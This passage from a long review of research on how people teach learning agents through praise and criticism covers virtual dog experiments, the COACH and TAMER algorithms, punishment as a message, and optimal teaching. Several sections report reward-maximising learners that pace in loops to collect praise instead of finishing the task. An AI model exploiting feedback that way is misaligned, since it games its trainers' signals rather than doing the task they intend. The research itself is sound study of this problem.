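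Ho and colleagues conclude that trainers did not remove the incentive to loop, since a trainer using rewards as incentives could have made the loop's total reward negative. They add that other loops might still have earned a net reward after seven days. The dog never paced back and forth on the path in front of a trainer who had seen seven perfect days, so we don't know whether pacing would have earned anything. The result for the one loop they did test is inconclusive.

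Trainers in the same experiments also kept track of how well the dog was doing. Their daily ratings of its ability correlated at about 0.95 with the true probability that it would follow the target policy. Ratings of its improvement since the previous day correlated less well, at 0.44 in the 2019 analysis of Experiment 2a but 0.85 in the 2015 analysis. Trainers therefore know enough about a learner to adjust their praise to its ability, even though they see only its actions.

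### Dogs that learn from the trainer

Ho and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 180 people divided among six kinds of learner. Training lasted ten game days of up to ten steps each. In Experiment 3, the learners responded to feedback, so trainers could see the consequences of the loops they had created.

Four of the learners maximised reward. Two learned by trial and error, using a version of the Q-learning algorithm that Sophie used. The other two had a map of the grid and planned ahead, like the VI-TAMER robots. In each pair, one learner started with neutral estimates of reward and the other with optimistic ones. An optimistic learner starts with high estimates for untried actions, so it tries them before settling on a route and is less likely to miss the route with the most reward.

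The remaining two learners treated feedback as evidence about the target policy, as SABL does, but they also took its strength into account. For feedback f between −1 and +1, they assumed that

P(f | correct action) ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(−2f))

P(f | wrong action) ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(2f))

Dividing the first by the second gives e^(2f). A "good dog" at +0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, and a biscuit at +1 is about 7.4 times as likely. Silence is equally likely after either, so the learner gains no information from it. One of these learners initially treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth a fixed +1, 0 or −1.

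To check that the task was teachable, Ho and colleagues first ran simulated trainers. One kind punished steps in the garden and steps backward and gave a large reward at the house, but did not praise the steps in between. It eventually taught all six learners. Another praised every correct step and punished every wrong one, and it worked mainly with the two learners that inferred the target policy. A lack of time would therefore not explain any failure by the human trainers.

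The human trainers got results like those of the simulated trainer that praised every correct step. They taught all six learners to keep mostly to the path, but only the two inferring learners reliably went into the house. The reward maximisers stayed outside and collected praise. The gap in success between the two types widened over the ten days in all three studies. The result held when the dog took a random step 20% of the time, when it took no random steps, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

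Trainers did not cut the praise that the learners were exploiting. In the first study, they praised correct steps before the house about as much for reward maximisers as for inferring learners (p = 0.86), and slightly more for planners than for trial-and-error learners. With the child, feedback on these steps didn't differ detectably between the six groups.

Trainers also tended to do worse with learners that were better at maximising reward. In both dog studies, they had less success with planners than with trial-and-error learners, and less with optimistic learners than with neutral ones. The weaker maximisers sometimes settled for the route to the house because they had never discovered that looping brought more reward. This matches Knox and Stone's result in the maze with a pit, where trainers did better with the weaker planner. The pattern was less clear with the child, where planners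 had less success overall than trial-and-error learners but improved faster over the ten days.

### What else could explain the loops

These experiments are strong evidence that most people's feedback doesn't suit a far-sighted reward maximiser. They are weaker evidence that people intend their feedback as a message, because people might create loops for other reasons.

Trainers may create positive reward cycles because they want to give incentives but are bad at it. Ho and colleagues note that these cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. The programmers of the circling bicycle certainly meant their numbers as rewards. The trainers' answers about which sequences a dog would like don't rule this explanation out, since someone can know that a dog would enjoy getting four praises and two scoldings without noticing that a particular route provides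 them.

Experiment 3 is evidence against this, because trainers watched the loops for ten days and kept praising. But a person can watch a dog pace up and down without realising that their own praise is the cause. The published comparison also covers only feedback for correct steps, so it doesn't show whether trainers scolded backward steps harder, which is the other way to remove a loop. That would be closer to what happened in Knox and Stone's maze, where trainers of the most far-sighted robots shifted towards criticism. The dog trainers didn't do enough to stop the loops, but some of them may have been trying.

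A useful experiment would tell some trainers that the dog tries to get as much praise as possible, tell others that it treats praise as a comment on its behavior, and tell a third group nothing. If the uninformed trainers behaved like those told that praise is a comment, and unlike those told that the dog seeks praise, the case that people use rewards as messages would be much stronger. If all three groups created the same loops, the more likely explanation would be that people can't design incentives for a sequence of steps.

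Trainers may also think of praise as an incentive but assume that the dog doesn't plan ahead. They could then reward every correct step without worrying that the dog would go in loops to earn more biscuits. Ho and colleagues counter that trainers expected dogs to accept two scoldings to get later praise. But trainers could expect a dog to like that sequence as a whole without expecting it to plan a route to obtain it.

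Ho and colleagues reason that if people teach with messages and real dogs only maximise rewards, dog training ought to fail, so dogs probably take feedback as communication. But a dog that gives little weight to future rewards, or finds pacing tiring, would learn from the same treats without understanding any message. TAMER's results show that a myopic learner can do well on ordinary human feedback.

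The tile-rewarding trainers are a problem for both views. Most of them had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when asked beforehand what they were to teach. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers were teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or that they expected the dog to know the difference between path and garden. Either would make their rewards a kind of message, but not the kind that the inferring learners are designed to interpret. If a trainer praises both the step forward and the step back, such a learner has equal evidence for each and will tend to repeat whichever it tried first. It could end up pacing back and forth, just as a reward maximiser would. People did teach these learners the whole task in Experiment 3, so they may reward tiles less when they watch one dog make progress than when they judge single steps.

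Assuming that each tile has a fixed worth can also mislead the learner. People took longer to train a learner that made this assumption than one that considered all 2,592 policies. Praise on the path initially led the slower learner to infer that path tiles were worth visiting for their own sake, and it needed extra feedback to learn that only the house mattered.

The trainers' fading praise doesn't fit a fixed label either. If +1 means "correct", they should give it for the hundredth correct step as readily as for the first. They may have been weaning the dog off praise, since they expected a bonus that depended on how well it did alone afterwards. They may have been praising improvement, and the dog had stopped improving, or they may have grown bored.

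Finally, the trainers were online workers who spent one short session with a cartoon dog. Unlike the owner of a real dog, they had no chance to learn from a long series of failures, and the biscuits they gave were free. The results describe how people teach by default, but don't show how an experienced trainer would handle a learner known to exploit praise.

### Why feedback might work better as a message

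*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) offers a theory of why people would teach this way. The theory distinguishes what an animal finds pleasant in itself, such as honey, from what it learns to value because it leads to something pleasant, such as walking to the hive. An animal on its own has to learn the value of such actions from experience, but a teacher may already know which ones are worth taking. The learner can then treat praise as information about an action's value instead of as a pleasure in itself.

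The theory also allows for a deeper change, in which the learner adopts the teacher's tastes. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys might be telling her that sharing leads to friendship, which she already wants. He might also hope she will come to enjoy sharing for its own sake.

Ho and colleagues give three main reasons why messages work better than incentives for teaching sequences of actions. The first is that messages take less work. A teacher using incentives must punish more detours as the task grows, whereas a teacher sending messages only has to comment on what the learner does.

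The effect of a message also lasts when the teacher is absent. If the daughter shares only to earn praise, she has no reason to continue when her father leaves the room, but if she has concluded that sharing is worthwhile, the lack of praise is no reason to change her mind.

Third, a message lets the learner draw conclusions about actions nobody has commented on. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach the counter and grab a knife, and the mother scolds at the first step. A child who considers why she scolded can infer that the rest of the plan is bad too, while one who only associates the scolding with nearby things has no more reason to avoid the knife than the refrigerator. SABL made a similar inference in the grid task, where it treated praise for one step as evidence about the destination.

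The 2017 paper draws on suggestive evidence from studies of children. In one, researchers gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, these children still ate more of it than children who had repeatedly tasted it without rewards. If the children had been eating it only for the rewards, they should have stopped when the rewards did. Other studies found that young children were more likely to follow their mother's rules in her absence if her feedback had been mild and sparing, which is easier to explain if the feedback carried a message than if it worked by force.

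The theory also predicts that animals with little ability to read intentions should seldom teach by reward and punishment. Biologists have found few clear cases of such teaching, though they once expected it to be widespread. Adult meerkats teach their pups by giving them dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, not by praise or blame. The closest case Ho and colleagues found is in courtship, where a female cowbird's wing stroke leads the male to repeat the song that prompted it. They acknowledge that such teaching may be hard to detect in the wild.

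Much of this support is indirect. Most of the evidence that children read a teacher's intentions comes from studies of imitation and demonstration, and Ho and colleagues say few researchers have tested the same abilities with praise and blame. The 2019 paper lists as an open question whether human or animal learners recognise a teacher's feedback as communication.

### Punishment as a message

Research on punishment between people gives more direct evidence of how people interpret feedback. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment*, reported that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as one that hurts. In some situations people even preferred the harmless kind. They looked for the message in a punishment, and expected wrongdoers to learn more when the message was easy to infer. The full account, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative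 Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), concludes that people treat punishment as a signal to interpret rather than a reward to maximise.

A punishment can't deter people if it leaves them no worse off, so these results are hard to explain if people think of punishment purely as a deterrent. However, the results mostly concern what people expect to work rather than what does work.

Ho and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who had punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the wrongdoer showed that they had understood the message. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) use the communicative view to explain why a mild punishment may be better when it isn't clear that someone did wrong. A heavy penalty would seem unfair, and it isn't needed if the aim is to communicate.

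Bystanders also learn from punishment. In four experiments with 890 people, *Crime Because Punishment* (2020) found that people take punishment as a sign that an act was harmful. But bystanders don't all draw the same conclusions. Dunlea and Heiphetz asked 171 children aged six to eight and 94 adults about people who had been to prison. The children expected "mean" people to come out nicer, while the adults did not and expected "nice" people to come out worse.

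Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a model that explains some of these differences. An observer assumes that whoever is in charge weighs up three things when choosing a punishment:

total utility = a × (benefit to the punisher) + b × (effect on the target) + c × (fit between punishment and wrongdoing)

The weights describe the punisher's motives: a is selfishness, b is bias for or against the target, and c is concern for justice. The observer sees only the punishment and has to infer both the weights and how wrong the act was. A harsh punishment could mean the act was very wrong or the punisher dislikes the target, and the observer's conclusion depends on what they believed beforehand.

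Radkani and colleagues tested this with invented acts such as "daxing", which nobody had an opinion about. When people knew that the authority cared about justice, punishment convinced them that daxing was wrong, and harsh punishment did so more than mild punishment. Punishment was much less convincing when the authority didn't particularly care about justice. People who had already learned that daxing was harmless instead judged the authority to be biased and less concerned with justice.

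In a further experiment, everyone read about the same four harsh punishments. People who already thought daxing was wrong and people who had no opinion about it but trusted the authority ended up rating its wrongness almost the same, with averages 0.05 points apart on a seven-point scale. People who began by thinking it harmless stayed 2 points away from those who thought it wrong. These two groups also ended up 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice, though neither had started with an opinion on that.

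Punishers seem to anticipate such judgements. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* describes a model in which people choose a punishment partly based on what observers will conclude about their motives. The model reproduces patterns of punishment from several earlier studies. A punishment can therefore reflect the punisher's concern for their reputation as well as their view of the act.

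The inferring learners in the dog experiments assume that feedback depends only on whether an action is correct, whereas human learners also consider what the teacher thinks of them. Ho and colleagues describe research on a "praise/criticism paradox", in which people who believed that a teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. Praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher expected little. Ho and colleagues say that their model could account for this only if feedback also depended on how competent the teacher thinks the learner is.

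## COACH: the same action is praised or scolded depending on past behaviour

Trainers tend to give less feedback as a learner improves. Cobot's users did so over several months and the Tetris trainers over a few games, and praise for the virtual dogs weakened after a run of perfect days. This could happen because people judge an action against what the learner usually does, or because they are tired, bored or satisfied. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked at whether some trainers would scold a step that others praised. Fatigue can make trainers stop giving feedback, but it can't explain why they would scold that step.

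### One step, three histories

Online workers had to train a cartoon dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green tiles. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), a doctoral thesis by one of the experiment's co-authors, describes a grid with two rows of five tiles. The dog started on the second tile of the bottom row, with the two green tiles between it and the yellow tile at the right-hand end.

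The researchers told trainers that earlier training had left their dog bad, alright or good at the task, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but first stepped left into the corner, so it needed seven steps to reach the goal. A good dog went up, along the top row and down to the goal in five steps.

After every step, the trainer moved a slider between punishment and treats, which the computer recorded as a number from −50 to 50. Each dog made three walks. It behaved according to its type on the first two, but on the third every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The table shows how trainers responded to the first step of the third walk, the step left into the corner.

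| Dog's first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad (so the dog is improving) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good (so the dog is getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Feedback for the improving dogs differed from feedback for each of the other groups (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons). Feedback for the unchanged and declining dogs didn't differ detectably. Each group's feedback differed from zero, at p < 0.01 for the unchanged dogs and p < 0.05 for the others.

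Fatigue probably doesn't explain this. Going by Wang's layout, trainers had judged 6 steps before the last walk if the dog was bad, 10 if it was good and 14 if it was alright. A few more movements of the slider are unlikely to turn praise into scolding.

The evidence that people actively praise a mediocre step is weaker because it relies on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would not have reached the usual threshold for significance. The mean of +9.8 is also far below the median of +24, so some trainers must have scolded the improving dog while others praised it strongly. MacGlashan and colleagues don't state how many people took part, but the means, spreads and test results suggest about 15 to 20 in each group.

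### Why the advantage?

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, the value of an action minus the value of the learner's usual behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper, they illustrate this with a choice between three actions. The actions are worth 10, 6 and 2 in total future reward, and the learner already behaves well in every other state.

| Learner's usual choice | Feedback on the best action (10) | Feedback on the middle action (6) | Feedback on the worst action (2) |
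| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst action | +8 | +4 | 0 |
| Middle action | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Best action | 0 | −4 | −8 |

The middle action earns +4 when the learner usually picks the worst action, 0 when it usually picks the middle one, and −4 when it usually picks the best. A trainer who gave such feedback would be praising partial progress, then expecting more as the learner improved.

Praise for the best action shrinks as the learner chooses it more often. If the learner picks the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, its usual behaviour is worth 2 + 8p, so the best action earns praise of 8 × (1 − p). That is 4 when the learner picks the best action half the time and 0.8 when it does so 90% of the time. Feedback also depends on the size of the improvement, so a learner that usually picks the worst action gets twice as much praise for the best action as for the middle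 one.

Textbooks on behaviour modification teach animal trainers to do all these things. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that fading praise saves the trainer effort, graded praise marks the behaviours that matter most, and praise for partial progress gives the learner a direction even far from the target behaviour. This is a good reason to build learners that can cope with such feedback, but it isn't evidence that untrained people give it.

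### Where the formula fails

The dog experiment can test the formula as well as the general idea. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1 and each green tile a much larger one. A dog that has always taken the alright route usually steps left, so that step has an advantage of 0. A good dog that steps left will need seven steps instead of five, so its step has an advantage of −2. The formula therefore predicts no feedback for the dog whose behaviour hasn't changed and the lowest score for the one whose behaviour has got worse.

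Trainers gave the unchanged dog an average of −18.3, clearly below zero. Their average for the declining dog was higher, although the difference could be due to chance.

Even the praise for the improving dog needs an extra assumption. A step's advantage is calculated as if the learner returns to its old habits afterwards. No trainer had seen a bad dog in the corner during the first two walks. If the dog would turn round there and walk across the green tiles as usual, stepping left only adds two steps to a bad walk, so its advantage is −2. The praise makes sense if trainers recognised the start of the alright route and expected the dog to follow it, in which case they were judging a change of plan rather than a single action.

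A mixture of the label and improvement readings fits these numbers at least as well. On this account, people scold the step left by default because it is wrong under the target policy, but they relent when it is a sign of progress. The unchanged dog had also ignored two rounds of feedback, which may have annoyed its trainers. The experiment shows that past behaviour affects feedback, probably including its sign, but it doesn't establish that feedback follows the formula.

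Other results also count against the idea that human feedback exactly matches the advantage. Trainers of the virtual dogs were still praising correct steps after seven perfect days, when the formula predicts no feedback. Wang accepts that the advantage can't represent human feedback perfectly and suggests looking for a better model.

### How COACH learns

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner for this kind of feedback and called it COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. On average, that estimate equals the advantage. COACH has no critic component and uses the person's feedback f instead:

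change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of picking action a in state s, and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for actions with higher probability being taken, and therefore updated, more often.

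Suppose the wavering dog on tile 3 has one adjustable number for stepping forward and one for stepping back, and each option's probability is proportional to e raised to its number. Both numbers start at zero, so each option has a 50% probability. The rule raises the chosen option's number by α × f × (1 − its probability) and lowers the other by the same amount. If α is 0.1 and a step forward earns +2, the numbers become +0.1 and −0.1, and the probability of stepping forward rises to 55%. Once that probability reaches 90%, the advantage of stepping forward is about 0.22, and a signal of that size changes each number by only 0.002, so the dog's habit settles as the praise shrinks.

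The argument that these updates lead uphill comes from a standard result, the policy gradient theorem. If ρ is the discounted total reward the learner can expect, the steepest way to increase it is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) × Σₐ ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the learner visits state s, giving later visits less weight. The learner samples states by visiting them and actions by taking them, so if f equals Q(s, a), its average update points in this direction. Subtracting V(s) makes no difference. The probabilities in any state add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and multiplying them all by the same V(s) still gives 0. Feedback equal to the advantage therefore also leads uphill on average, until the learner reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. A better policy may still exist further away.

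For the same reason, a generous trainer who adds the same amount to every signal in a given state does not change the average direction of learning under this basic rule. The rule also works if the trainer reports Q(s, a) itself, which is close to how TAMER's inventors thought of feedback. Knox and colleagues compared feedback to a noisy sample of the expected total "given the trainer's expectations of future behavior".

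The guarantee holds only if the trainer reports these quantities accurately, although the trainer can only estimate the policy they depend on.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues also found that COACH gives an update on the tenth step as much weight as one on the first, whereas the theorem gives later visits less weight. They still expect COACH to converge if the feedback is the advantage. If the trainer instead reports the task's reward, COACH behaves as if γ were 1. In their example, going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH goes left whatever γ is.

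Shah and colleagues' version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far, and credits each new signal to all earlier actions in the episode. They prove that it converges for three kinds of feedback: the task's reward, the advantage, and labels of 1 for correct actions and 0 for wrong ones.

The proof for labels assumes that the praise never stops. A learner that is always correct then collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, the highest total any policy can get. On the garden path, however, praise stops once the learner reaches the door. At γ = 0.99, walking there in four correct steps earns a total of about 3.9, while pacing between tiles 1 and 2 forever earns about 50. A learner that optimises this total, as E-COACH does, would have the same reason to stay outside as any other reward maximiser.

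### Real-time COACH

A robot may act dozens of times before a person can press a button. Real-time COACH handles this by doing the following on each time step:

1. It chooses an action and carries it out.
2. It adds up the trainer's latest button presses, so that several quick presses make a stronger signal.
3. It looks back d steps, to an action the trainer has had time to react to, and adds that action's gradient (divided by its probability) to a running record. Before doing so, it multiplies the record's existing contents by a number λ between 0 and 1.
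4. It changes the policy in the direction of the record, in proportion to the feedback.

The running record, called an eligibility trace, lets one signal affect a series of actions. With λ at 0, only one action gets credit. The closer λ is to 1, the further back the credit reaches.

MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot using time steps of 33 milliseconds. They set the delay d to 6 steps, which gave the trainer about 0.2 seconds to react. The trainer's buttons gave +1, −1 and +4. The decay parameter λ was 0.95 for +1 and −1, so an action lost half its credit in under half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, and the same loss took almost four minutes. A +4 at the end of a two-minute session therefore reinforced nearly everything the robot had done.

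Wang gives a practical reason for having two traces. In a pilot study, some people gave feedback so often that it could destabilise learning if the trace was long and the feedback gave only the sign of the advantage, not its size. A short trace suits frequent comments on single moves, leaving the long one for occasional feedback on a whole stretch of behaviour.

Long traces also weaken COACH's protection against positive reward cycles. With λ near 1, an action gets credit for the feedback on everything that follows, much as it would in a reward maximiser. Shah and colleagues show that this does no harm if the feedback is exactly the advantage, because later advantages average out to zero. Ordinary praise doesn't, so a learner with a long trace could learn to go round in circles to collect more praise. A trace that fades within half a second makes this unlikely.

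### Cliff world

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated grid of eight tiles by five. The learner started in one corner and had to reach the other end of the same edge without crossing the six tiles in between. Reaching the goal earned +5, and stepping on any of those six tiles earned −1. They trained each learner 99 times with each of three kinds of simulated feedback. Task feedback was these rewards and penalties, action feedback added +1 for each correct action, and improvement feedback was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy.

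| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Failed because of positive reward cycles | Learned well, slightly ahead of COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |

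Each algorithm did well with the feedback that suited its assumptions. A program that could see the learner's policy computed the improvement feedback from the formula behind COACH, so COACH's win with that feedback is weak evidence about human trainers. Its good results with action feedback are more informative, because that feedback didn't depend on the policy.

Wang adds that the simulated trainer gave improvement feedback on only about half of the steps, to imitate a person who gets tired. In a separate comparison, TAMER failed to converge when it received feedback on fewer than 60% of steps, while COACH's results were steady at 30% and above. The sparseness of the feedback, as well as its meaning, may therefore have contributed to TAMER's failures.

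The paper also describes TAMER oddly. The original algorithm learns from its prediction error, but the rule printed for the cliff world just adds α × f to the prediction after each signal. Suppose the middle action has earned +4 ten times and now starts to earn −4, with α at 0.2. Under the original rule, the prediction starts at about 3.6 and falls below zero after three criticisms. Under the printed rule, it starts at 8 and takes ten criticisms to reach zero. If the simulation used the printed rule, it made TAMER much slower to adapt to a changed standard than the real algorithm.

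Shah and colleagues later repeated the comparison in a ten-by-ten grid, describing TAMER with the prediction error included. TAMER still had difficulty with improvement feedback, so the earlier omission can't fully explain the problem. They note that TAMER ought to succeed if it could keep up with the changing policy, since the best action always has the highest advantage, as in every row of the three-action table. But its predictions mix advantages measured against different policies. Q-learning did well with improvement feedback this time, although they have no proof that it should. The comparison is a modest check because it used only ten runs for each learner.

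### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then tried Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. A trainer with a game controller taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- driving up to the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
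- hiding, by backing away from a nearby ball and turning away from a distant one
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- driving to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. To teach the robot to go back and forth, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot travelled between them. To teach it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used the ball to lure it there and then pressed +4. The robot later drove to the cylinder without the ball.

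COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only the three that didn't need to be taught in stages, and it tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to TAMER's use of each signal as a target for its predictions, and set up a situation that reliably made the robot forget. They taught it to stay still when it saw the ball, using rapid presses that added up to a large signal, and to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it stayed still. They praised it for this with a single press, and it then drove forward.

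Suppose the model predicts 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. The single press is worth +1, so the error is 1 − 5 = −4. With α at 0.3, the prediction for staying falls to 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. Driving forward now has the higher prediction, so praise for staying has made the robot leave. COACH would have made staying more likely, because any positive signal strengthens the action it follows.

This could not have happened under the rule printed for the cliff world, where a positive signal always raises the prediction. The robot's version of TAMER must have corrected its predictions in some way, so the criticisms in the two comparisons apparently apply to different algorithms.

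The unlearning is the more convincing of the robot results, because it follows from TAMER's arithmetic and people often give weaker praise over time. The score of five behaviours to three is much weaker evidence. The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately used the fading and graded praise that COACH was designed for, and the paper reports no repeated trials. TAMER also had no equivalent of the long trace behind the +4 button, and in the earlier version of the paper MacGlashan and colleagues say they expected TAMER to fail with the lure for that reason.

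### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on image features that the researchers had designed for a pink ball and an orange top. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced these features with a neural network that learned from images of the video game Minecraft. They first trained part of the network without human feedback, as in Deep TAMER, using 10,000 images.

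Deep COACH stores each signal with at most ten of the steps leading up to it and trains on random samples from this store. It also pushes the policy toward giving all actions similar probabilities. Because the learner always takes the most probable action, a few signals are then enough to change its behaviour, so the trainer can see that the feedback is working.

In one task, the learner had to find a gold block in a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both did so reliably after a few episodes. The original COACH, given the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating a single action, whatever feedback it received. In the other task, the learner had to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Deep COACH did this with occasional lapses, while Deep TAMER kept stopping and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than a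 hundred feedback signals.

Arumugam and colleagues report that trainers gave less feedback as the learner improved, and they describe this feedback as policy-dependent. But the trainers were two of the paper's authors, who knew the theory and may also have given less feedback because they were tired or satisfied. The researchers left a test with untrained people to future work.

Deep COACH has the same problem as Deep TAMER because it stores and reuses old feedback. Early praise stays in use after the trainer's standards have risen. Deep COACH corrects for any change in how likely the learner is to take an old action, but not for any change in how the trainer would judge that action.

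### Later evidence

In 2026, Bahrpeyma still cited the 2017 dog experiment as showing that feedback depends on the learner's policy, and concluded that the advantage represents feedback better than a reward does. Research since 2017 has added some indirect evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but little support for the advantage formula.

*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people teach differently when a robot makes errors, both when they must choose from fixed options and when they can teach freely. But a robot that makes errors also gives people different actions to respond to, so this finding does not by itself show that people judge the same action differently depending on past behaviour.

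In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people rated two robots, one made to look cute. The robot they saw first averaged 3.86 and the second 3.35, and the researchers suspect that the first served as a baseline. People also found the cute robot cuter if they had seen the ordinary one first. These are overall ratings of two different robots, so they show at most that people judge by comparison.

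The scattered ratings that Ji and Chen attribute to rising expectations are inconclusive, because their plots don't show whether ratings fell as the learner improved. The scatter was also less clear in bowling than in the two maze games.

Some evidence points the other way. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score, from 1 to 10, each selection a robot made while playing Set, a game in which players look for three cards that form a valid combination. On each board, the robot made several wrong selections in a scripted order before finding the answer. For each person, the researchers fitted a simple formula based on how many of the selected cards belonged to the answer and how many of the game's rules the selection satisfied. On average, the formula explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores,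 though it did not include the robot's earlier attempts.

That result leaves less room for past behaviour than the 2017 experiment would suggest, but the setting discouraged people from considering past behaviour. The scale ran from "very poor" to "excellent", and participants knew that the robot would not learn from them during the session. The 84% figure also includes correct selections, which scored 9.87 on average, compared with 4.20 for wrong ones, so it partly reflects the difference between success and failure.

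The same design could test policy dependence directly. On four boards, the robot made the same kind of wrong selection, which contained no cards from the answer but satisfied three of the four rules. It was the robot's first attempt on two boards, followed weaker attempts on the third, and followed selections containing cards from the answer on the fourth. If people judge a selection on its own merits, they should score it the same on all four boards.

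## How far people fall short of the best possible teaching of sequential tasks

People may teach deliberately and still give an artificial learner little useful information. To measure the shortfall, researchers compare them with the best teacher a particular learner could have. That teacher knows the target behaviour and exactly how the learner draws conclusions, and uses as few examples as possible. In most of this research, people demonstrate a task or choose examples of it instead of giving praise and criticism.

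### One walk that does more than three

Suppose a garden has two rows of five tiles. The house is at the right-hand end of the bottom row, the three tiles next to it are lawn, and the other six are paved. The dog knows that its trainer wants it to take the route home with the fewest penalty points, and that entering a paved tile or the house adds 1 point. It doesn't know whether entering a lawn tile adds 1, 2 or 4 points, so there are three possible goals. The correct value is 4. The trainer teaches by picking a starting tile and walking the dog home along the route with the fewest points, which never enters a lawn tile, whatever the starting tile.

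| Starting tile | Cost of crossing the lawn | Cost of keeping to the paving | Lawn costs the walk rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row, first tile | lawn cost + 4 | 5 | None |
| Top row, fourth tile | lawn cost + 1 | 2 | None |
| Bottom left corner | 3 × lawn cost + 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Middle of the lawn | lawn cost + 1 | 4 | 1 and 2 |

The first three walks together rule out one rival goal. The walk from the middle of the lawn rules out both, because only a dog that counts the lawn as 4 would refuse the tempting short way home from there.

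Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, define an optimal teaching sequence as the shortest set of examples that rules out every candidate except the target. The teaching dimension is the length of that sequence for the hardest target. In this garden it is two examples. If the lawn cost is 2, the trainer needs one walk from the corner to rule out a cost of 1 and another from the middle of the lawn to rule out a cost of 4.

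The best teaching depends on the learner. A dog that only copied steps, without working out the penalty for walking on the lawn, would need to see what to do on every tile.

### Choosing where to start

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, studied this kind of teaching with a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means working backwards from someone's behaviour to the reward they seem to be pursuing. The learner assumes that each square's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as its type of terrain. Let w be the list of weights, and let μ(s, a) list how much of each feature the teacher will meet after taking action a in state s, with later squares discounted. If the teacher chooses a when b was available, the learner concludes that

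w · μ(s, a) ≥ w · μ(s, b)

and discards every set of weights that breaks this rule. Its remaining uncertainty is the share of possible weights that survive, which Cakmak and Lopes estimated by drawing weights at random and counting the survivors.

Finding the best set of demonstrations would mean comparing a huge number of combinations, so the teaching algorithm picks demonstrations one at a time. It works out the best route from every possible start, shows the route that would leave the fewest candidate weights, and repeats until the uncertainty is low enough. If each start has a single best route, this method provably eliminates at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many weights as the best possible set would.

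They tried it on four navigation tasks. In Tasks 1 and 2, a robot had to reach a star across two kinds of terrain. Both kinds drained the battery equally in Task 1, but in Task 2 one drained it ten times as much as the other. In Tasks 3 and 4, the robot could go to a star or a diamond. The two were worth the same in Task 3, but the diamond was worth twice as much in Task 4. Tasks 1 and 2 each needed only one demonstration, which started where two routes to the star were almost equally good. Tasks 3 and 4 needed more than one, because a single walk to the star could just mean that the teacher dislikes the diamond. A learner that saw routes from random starting squares needed about 16 times as many demonstrations in the first two tasks and 8 times as many in the others.

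Eighty online workers then taught one task each. They clicked on a starting square, and the program drew the best route from there, so nobody could demonstrate a wrong move. Half of them were asked only to choose informative paths. The other half were also advised, based on the algorithm, to show all the types of terrain and to show what to do where several routes look good, because a learner gains little from a path if the alternatives are obviously bad.

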